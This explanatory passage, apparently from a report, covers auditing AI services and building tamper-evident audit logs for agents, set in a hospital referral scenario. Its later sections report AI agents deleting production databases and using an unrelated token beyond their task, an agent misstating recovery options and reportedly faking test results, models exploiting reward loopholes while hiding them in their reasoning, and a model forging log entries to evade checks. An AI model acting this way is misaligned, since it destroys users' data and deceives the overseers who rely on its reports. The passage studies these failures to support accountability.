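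*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents an audit for models whose weights are public. The auditor sends the service 200 requests, then runs the advertised model locally to see how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. The score for a reply is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ)/√(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, minus the logarithm of its probability, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal the model would produce at that point. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor corrects for this by choosing the temperature at which the scores average about zero. The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

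The researchers tried the audit on 26 services that appeared to be honest, and the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. They then simulated cheating by mixing in replies from other models. When one reply in ten came from a substitute, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The results for one advertised model, Qwen3.8-27B, with each provider's default settings, show where it fails:

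| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Share of audits that detected it |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, run by an outside provider | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, run by its developer | 0% |

The audit's success with Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model, depended on who was running that release. Doubling the requests to 400 didn't help with the developer's version. Still, an audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in service charges, so a hospital could run one every week. At the highest false-alarm rate, weekly audits of an honest provider would produce three or four false alarms a year.

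Older tests did worse in the same comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced a test that also needs only one reply per question. An adapted version detected none of the simulated cheating when replies were short and a tenth of them came from the main substitute model.

For models with secret weights, *KBF* (2026) compares the suspect service with the developer's official one, using questions near the limit of the official model's knowledge, where a cheaper model often answers differently. In a test covering 16 services, the method detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms on 16 honest controls. With so few controls, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 17%. A dishonest reseller could also prepare for such tests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites research in which a weaker model learned to imitate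 the fingerprint that auditors look for.

Even a successful audit wouldn't identify which model labeled the woman's letter. It could show that a tenth of a service's replies came from a substitute model, but either model might have produced her label.

### Records of training data

If the hospital establishes that the right version ran, the fault may lie in the data used to train it. Records of training data have long been poor. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group led by Shayne Longpre, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that popular hosting sites omitted licences more than 70% of the time and had licence error rates above 50%. A licence doesn't affect how well a model reads letters, but it is one of the easiest facts about a dataset to record.

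Later research found gaps on a larger scale. *ES-Trace* cites a study by Stalnaker and colleagues that examined 760,000 models and 175,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Most of this research examined what developers had declared, so it couldn't detect datasets they hadn't mentioned.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The template is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, but providers of models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the Act's rules on marking AI content.

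AIAL, a research group in Dublin, grades the summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries that it found and 46 models that it believes should have one but don't. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+. The small developer Pleias got an A+ on both measures for one of its summaries, so the template allows a fuller account. The grades are based on AIAL's own judgement of what the law requires, and no regulator has endorsed them.

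The omissions are easier to verify than the grades. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here!* (2026) reviewed the summaries available in early August. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. The template asks which websites a provider collected text from, but no provider had named them.

Even a complete summary would describe the data for the whole model, but the hospital needs to know about rheumatology letters. The vendor's records would be more useful because they could show how many letters the vendor used to adapt the model, how many were handwritten, how many described giant cell arteritis, and who decided the correct labels.

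### Why influence estimates are approximate

The most direct way to test whether a training letter contributed to the error is to retrain the model without it and see whether the label changes. Testing each of 5,000 training letters this way requires retraining the model 5,000 times, and far more if groups of letters must also be tested. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) calls methods that need repeated retraining infeasible for even moderately sized models.

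Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Let L(x) be minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "routine" for the woman's letter, and let L(z) be the model's loss (its measured error) on training letter z. If there were n training letters, removing z would change L(x) by roughly

(1/n) × ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each ∇ is a gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. A positive result means that "routine" would have been less likely without z, so z contributed to the error.

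The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss and that removing one letter would barely move the weights. Large language models often don't meet the first condition. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* cites studies that found the estimates unstable and inaccurate for larger networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites others in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed data or changed its weight in training.

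Repetition in the training data makes attribution less reliable, even with exact retraining. Suppose a model wrongly treats new headaches in older patients as routine because 200 training letters did so. Removing any one letter would hardly change the output, so each could get a low score even though together they caused the error. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) identifies redundant and distracting text as reasons that attribution performs worse.

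A high score can be misleading too. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that it may reflect a feature that occurs alongside the relevant one. For example, a training letter might score highly because it came from the same practice and used the same standard phrases. Different methods can also point to different data, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose the method that supports their preferred claim. A vendor in a legal dispute would have a reason to do that.

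Influence scores are therefore better as leads than as proof. If they point to the 200 headache letters, the vendor can correct or remove the whole group, retrain the model once, and run the woman's letter again. This would give much stronger evidence than the scores, especially if the vendor repeated the training a few times to allow for chance.

### Whether a citation supports the claim

It is much easier to establish which documents a model used when it answered. If the system writes "routine, under section 4 of the clinic's guideline", the hospital has to check that the guideline has a section 4 and that the section supports the label. The hospital can also check an event log to see whether the software gave the model that page. If it didn't, the model may have written the citation from memory, even if the citation is correct.

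*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes sources that don't exist from real sources that don't support the claims citing them. It reports a 2025 test of AI research tools in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's tool and 94% for Claude with search. On a harder set of tasks taken from real use, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests used different questions and scoring, so the lower figure doesn't mean the tools got worse.

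A working link is weak evidence that a source supports the claim citing it. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but every provider's models scored lowest on factual accuracy. Accuracy fell as the models searched more, even though the links looked just as good.

Sometimes the source that supports a chatbot's claim is not the one cited next to it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) traced claims in chatbot answers to the pages behind them. The citation next to the claim accounted for the largest share of supported claims, 30% to 46%. Others were supported by a different page cited in the same answer, or by a search result that the chatbot never cited. Claims with no support in any of these pages were less factual. A reader who checks only the nearest link could therefore reject a true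 claim that has a good source.

Court records show how often invented citations get past a professional. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database that, with some exceptions, includes only cases where a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*).

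Charlotin's database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The quarterly count fell during the year from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, but part of the fall could be a delay in finding cases. The figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 older cases. The database had only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older cases since then. The counts for the latest quarters may grow in the same way.

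Courts also find it harder to notice that a real case has been misdescribed than that a case has been invented. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware brief that a lawyer had revised with AI. When the other side complained of fabricated quotations, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Software that checks only whether a cited case exists would have passed the corrected brief.

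### Lot codes and recalls

Once the hospital finds one wrong label, it needs to know which other patients are at risk. Food companies have the same problem when a batch makes people ill, and they solve it with lot codes. The FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* sets the US rules for these codes on foods such as fresh-cut produce. A company assigns a code when it first packs a listed food or transforms it, for example by mixing lots. Companies that only ship the food must keep the existing code. Companies normally have 24 hours to provide their records if the FDA asks for them.

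Good records can make tracing very fast. *Food Traceability on Blockchain* reports that Walmart, in a pilot with IBM, cut the time to trace mangoes to their origin from seven days to 2.2 seconds. The seven days was how long it took to trace a packet of mangoes that a Walmart manager had bought, according to LF Decentralized Trust, the body behind the software. The 2.2 seconds was the time needed to look up records that suppliers had already entered in a shared system. Most of the gain probably came from having the records in one place, which an ordinary shared database could also provide.

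A lack of such records may have slowed the tracing of a large outbreak in 2026. By early August, the states involved had 21,393 cases of infection with the parasite Cyclospora, according to *15 states now implicated in Cyclospora outbreak* (Beach, 2026). The FDA's *Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026) links the outbreak to iceberg lettuce from central Mexico that Taylor Farms de Mexico recalled. The tracing took weeks, and *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11* (Marler, 2026) attributes much of the delay to records between the packer and the restaurants that "likely" lacked a matching lot code. That explanation is still unconfirmed, and Marler's law firm represents many of the victims.

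Companies originally had to comply with the FDA's Food Traceability Rule by 20 January 2026, but Congress has barred the agency from enforcing it before 20 July 2028. Congress also told the FDA to look for ways to make the lot-tracking requirements more flexible. According to Marler, the funding bill due by 11 December 2026 will determine whether that instruction continues. Beach (2026) reports in *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule* that the FDA has drafted guidance that would reduce some companies' duties.

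The hospital can use the model version as its lot code. Suppose the system reads 1,000 letters a week, and specialists discover that version 4.2, which ran for three weeks, ignored the second page of scanned letters. If the hospital stored the version with every label, it could find the 3,000 letters that version read, and specialists could start with those marked routine. If the hospital knew only that the fault began at some point in the past six months, it might have to check 26,000 letters. At 5 units per review, that would cost 130,000 units instead of 15,000, and it would take longer to find the patients most at risk.

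The code has to change whenever the vendor changes the weights, the instructions or the scanning software, since any of these changes could introduce a fault. It also has to stay with the label if the hospital copies the label to the GP or another clinic. Finally, the code has to be accurate. If the vendor's supplier sent a tenth of the letters to a cheaper model without recording the switch, a recall of that model would miss the patients whose letters it handled.

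## Building an audit trail that shows tampering

A recall by model version works only if nobody has changed the version numbers in the log. Most logs are ordinary files or database tables, which an administrator can edit. Linux's standard audit logs, for example, are plain text files that an administrator can change without leaving a trace, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Right to History*.

Suppose the vendor hosts the hospital's log. Three entries record that the 71-year-old woman's letter arrived, that the system marked it routine and that a clerk filed it as routine without opening it. After the woman loses her sight, an administrator at the vendor changes "routine" to "urgent" in the second entry. It now looks as if the system was right and the clerk overruled it. The change takes one command, and the altered entry looks like any other.

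### A hash chain

A hash chain links the entries, so that changing one affects the hashes of all the later ones. For each new entry, the software joins the previous entry's hash to the new text and hashes the result:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ is its hash, and ‖ means joining the two together. The first entry uses a fixed starting value. The hashes in this example are invented and shortened to four characters:

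| Entry | Previous hash | Own hash | Own hash if the second entry says "urgent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 Letter arrived | 0000 | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 09:15 System marked it routine | 3fa1 | 9c27 | b814 |
| 11:40 Clerk filed it as routine, unopened | 9c27 | e50b | 46d2 |

An auditor checks the chain by recalculating every hash. If the administrator changes only the word, the second entry's text hashes to b814, but the stored hash is still 9c27. If the administrator replaces the stored hash too, the new hash won't match the "previous hash" in the third entry.

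Nakrani (2026) tested a small program of this kind in *AuditWeave*. The program detected all 2,000 random alterations, which included edits, deletions, insertions and reorderings. Checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds.

That speed also helps a forger. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage can change an entry and then recalculate every later hash. At the recording speed Nakrani measured, rebuilding 100,000 entries would take about four seconds, and the new chain would pass every check. In the example, the altered chain would end in 46d2 instead of e50b, but only someone who had kept e50b could detect the change. The administrator could also delete the third entry, because the first two form a valid chain without it.

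### Signatures, timestamps and write-once storage

If the logging software signs each hash, an administrator who doesn't have the private key can't rebuild the chain. Signing is fast. *MemLineage* (2026) measured 27 microseconds to make a signature and 81 to check one. But if the key is on the same server as the log, the administrator can probably use it. A separate signing device makes the key harder to steal, though someone who controls the server may still be able to get false entries signed. A Nikon camera had a similar problem when it signed pictures it should have rejected.

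A trusted timestamp adds a signature from an outside party. The software sends a hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the time, signs both and returns the result. The authority never sees the entries. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), committing a hash this way can show that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time. If the vendor has the newest hash timestamped every night, an administrator who rewrites March's entries in June can get only a June timestamp for the new version. The hospital would notice this if it knew to expect a timestamp for each night in March.

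Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting data until a set date. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists it as one option for storing a log. Unlike a hash chain, write-once storage can prevent tampering as well as reveal it, but it protects only the entries that reach it. An administrator might alter an entry before the logging software stores it, or redirect the software to another disk.

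Permanent storage also makes it harder to erase a patient's data. Zhang suggests encrypting the entries and calculating the hashes from the encrypted text. Destroying a patient's key would then make their entries unreadable without breaking the hashes. Zhang's prototype doesn't do this yet.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a chain like the one above, an auditor needs the text of every later entry, up to a hash the auditor trusts. Checking the woman's letter could require handing over thousands of other patients' records.

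A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until only one hash, the root, is left. With four entries, the root is

H(H(a₁ ‖ a₂) ‖ H(a₃ ‖ a₄))

where H is the hash function and a₁ to a₄ are the hashes of the entries. To prove that the second entry is in the log, the vendor supplies that entry, a₁ and H(a₃ ‖ a₄). The auditor calculates the root from these and compares it with a trusted copy. The other three entries stay private, provided their text is too varied for anyone to guess and hash.

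Doubling the number of entries in the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes. A log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes. Zhang's proofs for a log of 10,000 entries had 14 hashes. Each proof took 19 milliseconds to produce because the prototype loaded the whole tree every time, which also made a test with 100,000 entries impractical.

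A consistency proof is a similar short list of hashes. It shows that an earlier version of the log is the beginning of the current one, so nobody has changed or removed the old entries since that version.

### Lodging the newest hash with an outsider

All these checks compare the log with a hash or root that the auditor trusts. If the auditor gets that value from the person who altered the log, the comparison is worthless, so someone outside the operator's control needs to hold a copy of the value.

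The hospital could do this itself. If the vendor sends the hospital the hash e50b at the end of the day, the hospital will notice if the vendor later presents a chain ending in 46d2. This protects the hospital from the vendor, but not the patient if the hospital and vendor collude, so her lawyer would want a hash held by a regulator or a timestamp authority.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured what each layer of protection adds in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Their prototype logs an AI agent's actions in batches of 100 and builds a Merkle tree for each batch. It then publishes a hash of each root on a public blockchain, a shared ledger designed so that no single organisation can rewrite it. They tried each attack at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries:

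| Protection | Edits and deletions detected | Changes of order detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Hash chain and Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| All of these and a published hash | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A hash chain alone does not detect changes to the last entry, because no later entry depends on it. In a fork, the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Both versions pass the internal checks, so the auditor needs the published hash to find out which came first.

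At the network prices Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, publishing the hashes for 100,000 entries would cost $6,885 on the Ethereum blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. With three entries for each of 1,000 letters a week, the hospital would log 156,000 entries a year, which would cost about $11,000 on Ethereum or $4 on the cheaper network. But the hospital doesn't need a blockchain if everyone involved can agree on a timestamp authority, which the researchers accept may be simpler and cheaper.

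Entries written since the last published hash can still be changed without detection. If the hospital's log were hashed in batches of 100 entries, a hash would be published about every six hours, so a vendor that noticed an error quickly might have time to hide it. Publishing the newest hash every minute would cut that time to about a minute.

### Integrity, completeness and truth

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the software wrote them. It is complete if nothing is missing, and true if the entries were accurate when written.

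| Problem in the hospital's log | Property lost | Can cryptography reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes "routine" to "urgent" | Integrity | Yes, if an outsider holds a later hash |
| Someone deletes the clerk's entry | Completeness | Yes, if an outsider holds a later hash |
| The software never records the clerk's action | Completeness | No |
| The software records that the clerk opened the letter, but the clerk didn't | Truth | No |

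An audit trail can lose entries without anyone tampering with it. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested software that approves or blocks an agent's actions and records each decision in a hash chain. In one setup, the database confirmed new entries before it had saved them to disk. In five crashes, the database lost the records of seven decisions that the software had already sent out. Every chain still passed verification, because the missing entries were at the end.

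With the normal setting, the software waits until the log entry is on disk before it sends out a decision. In 70 runs, 65 of which included a deliberate fault such as a full disk or a broken network connection, the log lost none of the decisions that the software sent out. The drawback is that a strictly configured agent must stop when the log fails. The software also allows an agent to continue and record the gap, which a hospital might prefer for urgent bookings. The log also contained 287 decisions that never reached the program that requested them, so an entry doesn't prove that the agent acted.

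Waiting for the disk also can't help with actions that bypass the recording software. Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove a more general limit in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Suppose a company claims that a person approves every email its agent sends, and the agent's log shows three emails, all approved. The log would be identical if the agent had also sent a fourth email without approval and left it out, so no check of the log alone can confirm the claim.

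Confirming that every email was approved requires independent records of all the emails, such as the mail server's, and of the approvals. A single email missing from a complete record of approvals is enough to disprove it. The hospital could similarly check the log against the GP practices' records. If the practices sent 1,003 letters in a week and the log has 1,000, someone needs to look for the other three.

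In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on working agents. An agent's harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, usually also writes the log. The researchers made one harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The harness's hash chain passed verification all 28 times, because the software had hashed the false records just as it would true ones. A second record, kept outside the harness, revealed the changes in all 28 runs.

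In a harder test, with the rules for comparing records fixed in advance, the second record exposed 64 of 66 alterations. The check for added or changed text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The comparison also found that in 19 of 28 runs, an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left out actions the model had requested.

Comparing a record with a second one is a much better way to detect tampering than reading it carefully. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, identified 37% of altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of unaltered ones. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the framework, though this finding comes from language models that read the source code.

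A second record can contain the same falsehood as the first. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed the result of a software test from fail to pass before either the model or the log received it, so the independent record of the model's messages also contained the false result. The change showed up only in a separate record of which programs had run and whether they had ended with an error. The hospital has no comparable way to find out whether a clerk who opened a letter read it.

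### Certificate Transparency

The web already has a working system of public logs and outside checks. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate authority's statement that a particular public key belongs to that site. An intruder who can issue false certificates can impersonate the bank.

An intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in 2011. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found that the intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed certificates and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers, and someone had tampered with them. Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* explains that Fox-IT therefore couldn't treat the absence of suspicious entries as evidence that nothing else had happened.

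Investigators listed 531 false certificates, but CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)* says the exact number cannot be established because logs were deleted. False certificates were used for almost two months to spy on email and web browsing in Iran, according to ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, and DigiNotar went bankrupt.

Certificate Transparency, created after this breach, ensures that a certificate authority no longer holds the only record of the certificates it issues. The authority submits each new certificate to public logs, which return signed promises to include it within a set time. Major browsers reject certificates without such promises. *VCT* (2026) describes how the logs' Merkle tree structure lets outsiders check that a certificate is present and that entries have only been added. Monitors search the logs for certificates that a website's owner didn't request. An intruder can still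 get a false certificate issued, but those browsers will reject it unless it is submitted to the logs, where monitors can find it.

Publishing records helps only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), outsiders reported the certificates, partly through the Certificate Transparency mailing list. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

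Cloudflare runs such logs and sells monitoring to others, but it had missed the certificates. "We failed three times," it admitted, according to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. Its system didn't send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses, and it hadn't filtered its alerts well enough to make them useful. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* says alerts now leave out routine certificates Cloudflare manages.

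A hospital can't publish referral letters, but it could publish the root of its log each day. Each GP practice could then ask for proof that the log includes every letter it sent. The practices would be good monitors because they already know which letters should be there. This model fits chatbot conversations less well. *VCT* notes that normal use of a chatbot can change existing records as well as add new ones, so checking that the log has only grown isn't enough.

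### How well the 2026 prototypes have been tested

| Prototype | Speed | Result of attacks or faults |
|---|---|---|
| Nakrani | 22 microseconds per entry | Detected all 2,000 alterations |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 microseconds per entry | Detected every attack with all layers in place |
| Zhang | About 400 actions per second | Detected a direct edit of one entry |
| Shaw | 58.5 decisions per second | Lost no decisions with the normal setting |
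| Ojewale and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported |

All these results are self-reported. The speeds aren't comparable, because Nakrani timed only recording an entry, while Shaw timed a whole decision, including the policy checks and the wait for the disk. Even at Shaw's speed, the hospital could record a week's 3,000 entries in under a minute.

A simple edit is mathematically certain to break a hash chain, so the perfect detection rates in Nakrani's 2,000 trials mainly show that the program has no serious bugs. The trials didn't include an attacker who rebuilds the whole chain, and Zhang's prototype has no defence against an administrator who can stop the software and rebuild the log.

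Ojewale and colleagues designed their prototype to connect technical events, such as a new model version, with the human decisions behind them, such as who approved it and why. In their hypothetical example, a clinic finds delays in following up test results, and investigators can see which version was in use and when someone changed its instructions. They say their software adds only modest overhead, but give no measurements. They also say an auditor can recalculate the chain of hashes to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log, but this works only if the auditor has a trusted copy of the newest hash, and the prototype doesn't store one with an outside party.

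Dai and colleagues came closest to testing a realistic attack. They gave a language model their checking rules and the second record, then asked it to add false text to agents' logs without being detected. All 65 attempts with new wording failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the log succeeded. A stricter version of the check, with one line of code repaired, stopped all 50 attempts in a second round. It also flagged two of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

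## What an AI agent's log must contain

Hash chains protect what the logging software records, but they don't help if the software leaves out a fact an investigator needs. Suppose the vendor turns the referral system into an agent that also books appointments, writes to patients and closes referrals. One letter may then lead to a dozen steps, and a mistake in any of them can delay a patient's care.

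### The fields and the questions they answer

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. They list what a log should capture each time an agent uses a tool, from the original task to the rule that allowed the action. Their list leaves out the model version and settings, which the hospital would need for a recall. With those added, the log of a booking might look like this:

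| Field | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What did someone ask for? | "See urgent patients within one day" |
| Model version and settings | Which system acted? | Version 5.1, temperature 0.7, the hospital's instructions of 3 March |
| Retrieved material | What information did the model have? | Both pages of the letter and section 4 of the guideline |
| Tool call and result | What did the agent do, and what happened? | Searched for free appointments and found three |
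| Permission | Which rule allowed it? | May book but not cancel, until 10:15 |
| Human approval | Who agreed, and to what? | Clerk 12 approved the date at 09:21 |
| Chain of delegation | On whose behalf did it act? | The clinic manager, through the hospital's agent |

Some of these fields are easy to record badly. An approval is weak evidence if the log doesn't show what was on the clerk's screen, because the clerk may have clicked "yes" without seeing the date. The log should record the result of each tool call, since the call may have failed. It should also include calls the software refused, because repeated refusals may be the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

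Links between entries matter too. If the booking entry points to the search result and the instruction it relied on, an investigator can work backwards from the bad appointment. Surapani and colleagues say these links take more resources to record and search than any other part of a log. One option they mention is to keep full detail for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest.

### Passing a task to another firm's agent

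Suppose the hospital's agent correctly marks a patient urgent, then asks an agent at a scheduling company to make the booking. The patient gets an appointment in eleven weeks. The two firms' logs contain these entries:

| Entry | Log | What it records | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Hospital | The clinic's instruction to see urgent patients within one day | |
| H2 | Hospital | The model marks patient 4471 urgent | |
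| H3 | Hospital | The request "Book the first free appointment for patient 4471", with permission to book until 10:15 | H1, H2 |
| S1 | Scheduling company | The same request arrives | H3 |
| S2 | Scheduling company | The agent searches the ordinary calendar, where the first free date is in eleven weeks | S1 |
| S3 | Scheduling company | The agent books that date | S2 |
| H4 | Hospital | Confirmation of the date arrives | S3 |

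If the hospital had logged only that it sent a request, the late date would look like the company's fault. H3 shows that the hospital's agent left out the word "urgent". S2 shows that the omission mattered, because the company's agent searched the ordinary calendar. H4 shows that the hospital also failed to check the date against the instruction in H1.

The entries can be matched because the company copied the identifier H3 into its own log. Matching them by time alone would be less reliable. If the company's clock ran five seconds slow, the request would seem to arrive before the hospital sent it. Both organizations should also store a hash of the message. If the hashes differ, either the message changed on the way or one of the logs is wrong.

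A delegation record shows what authority the hospital passed on. In one scheme that Surapani and colleagues describe, the software signs a record of the human's authorisation at the start, and each agent adds a signed entry when it passes the task on. No agent should pass on more permissions than it received, so the scheduling company's agent couldn't let a third agent cancel appointments. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe a similar move in a report on managing agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. The move is towards agents that identify themselves and prove whom they act for, instead of logging in as the user.

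These signatures don't show that the clinic manager wanted an appointment in eleven weeks, and more cryptography can't show it either. Most organisations can't yet trace actions even this far. A 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata, which Surapani and colleagues cite, found that only 28% could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. Tracing actions across organisations is harder still, because each organisation checks only its own part of the chain.

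### What the records settled after a database deletion

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the system when it hit a problem with login credentials. It responded by deleting, in nine seconds, a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held both the live data and its backups.

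Crane published the command, which names the operation and the volume. The agent had authorised the command with an access token, a kind of password for software, which it took from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew that it also allowed deletions.

Railway's statements support the part of the account about its service. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway support thread about another customer's deletion on 13 April, an employee confirmed that deletions through this route were immediate and permanent. Deletions through Railway's website had a 48-hour recovery window. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered PocketOS's data and now applies the 48-hour window to both routes.

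These records show what the agent did and why nothing stopped it, but not why the model chose to delete anything. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version and had broken its rule against destructive commands. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as the agent "on the record". But the model wrote it after the event, from the text in the conversation, and it may be only a plausible explanation. It is useful because an investigator can check its claims, such as whether the rule was in the agent's instructions and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation before it sent the command.

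The token is weak evidence of who acted, because it identifies only an account. A server log with nothing else in it would look the same if an employee had typed the command. Surapani and colleagues consider such calls more dangerous than ones without valid credentials, because they look legitimate. Linking the command to the agent at PocketOS would require the record of the Cursor session. Outsiders haven't seen that record in full, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry still describes the agent's role as reported.

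An earlier case shows that an agent's own account can misstate the damage it caused. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin's business, SaaStr, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work, but he recovered the data. The Stack quotes Replit documentation stating that a restore does cover database changes. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry notes that the agent also reportedly produced fake test results.

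### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Bengio and colleagues recommend logging this reasoning, including the plans the agent rejected. The reasoning is better evidence than a later confession because the model produced it before the action, but it can omit the real reasons for the choice.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning honestly reports what changed their answers. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole more than 99%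 of the time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Later tests found written reasoning more informative when the behaviour was complicated. A model can follow a simple hint without writing any steps, but METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) used hints too complex for that, and the written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used them. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models had trouble hiding a harmful aim if the task was too hard to do without written reasoning.

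An agent's logged reasoning is therefore more useful to an investigator for some questions than for others. If an agent searched several files for a token and then built a command, its reasoning probably contains traces of the plan. But if a casual phrase in a GP's letter ("she does worry a lot") made the model less likely to mark a patient urgent, the phrase may well not appear in the reasoning, so its absence would be weak evidence that it had no effect.

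### Replaying an action

When investigators rerun the model to test a suspected cause, the software must supply the recorded tool results instead of calling the real tools. Real calls might book a second appointment or delete another database, and the calendar will have changed since the first run.

The replay may also give a different answer from the original run. Even with the random choice of words turned off, tiny rounding differences on the server can change a word and everything after it. If the hospital's agent leaves out "urgent" in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 replays would all include it. A series of correct replays therefore doesn't rule out that the agent left out "urgent" in the original run.

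Changing one input and comparing many runs is more informative. If the agent leaves out "urgent" in 20 of 50 runs with the original letter, but in only 2 of 50 with the GP's phrase removed, the phrase very probably makes the error more common. That doesn't prove the phrase caused the original error, which might have happened anyway.

### Private data in full logs

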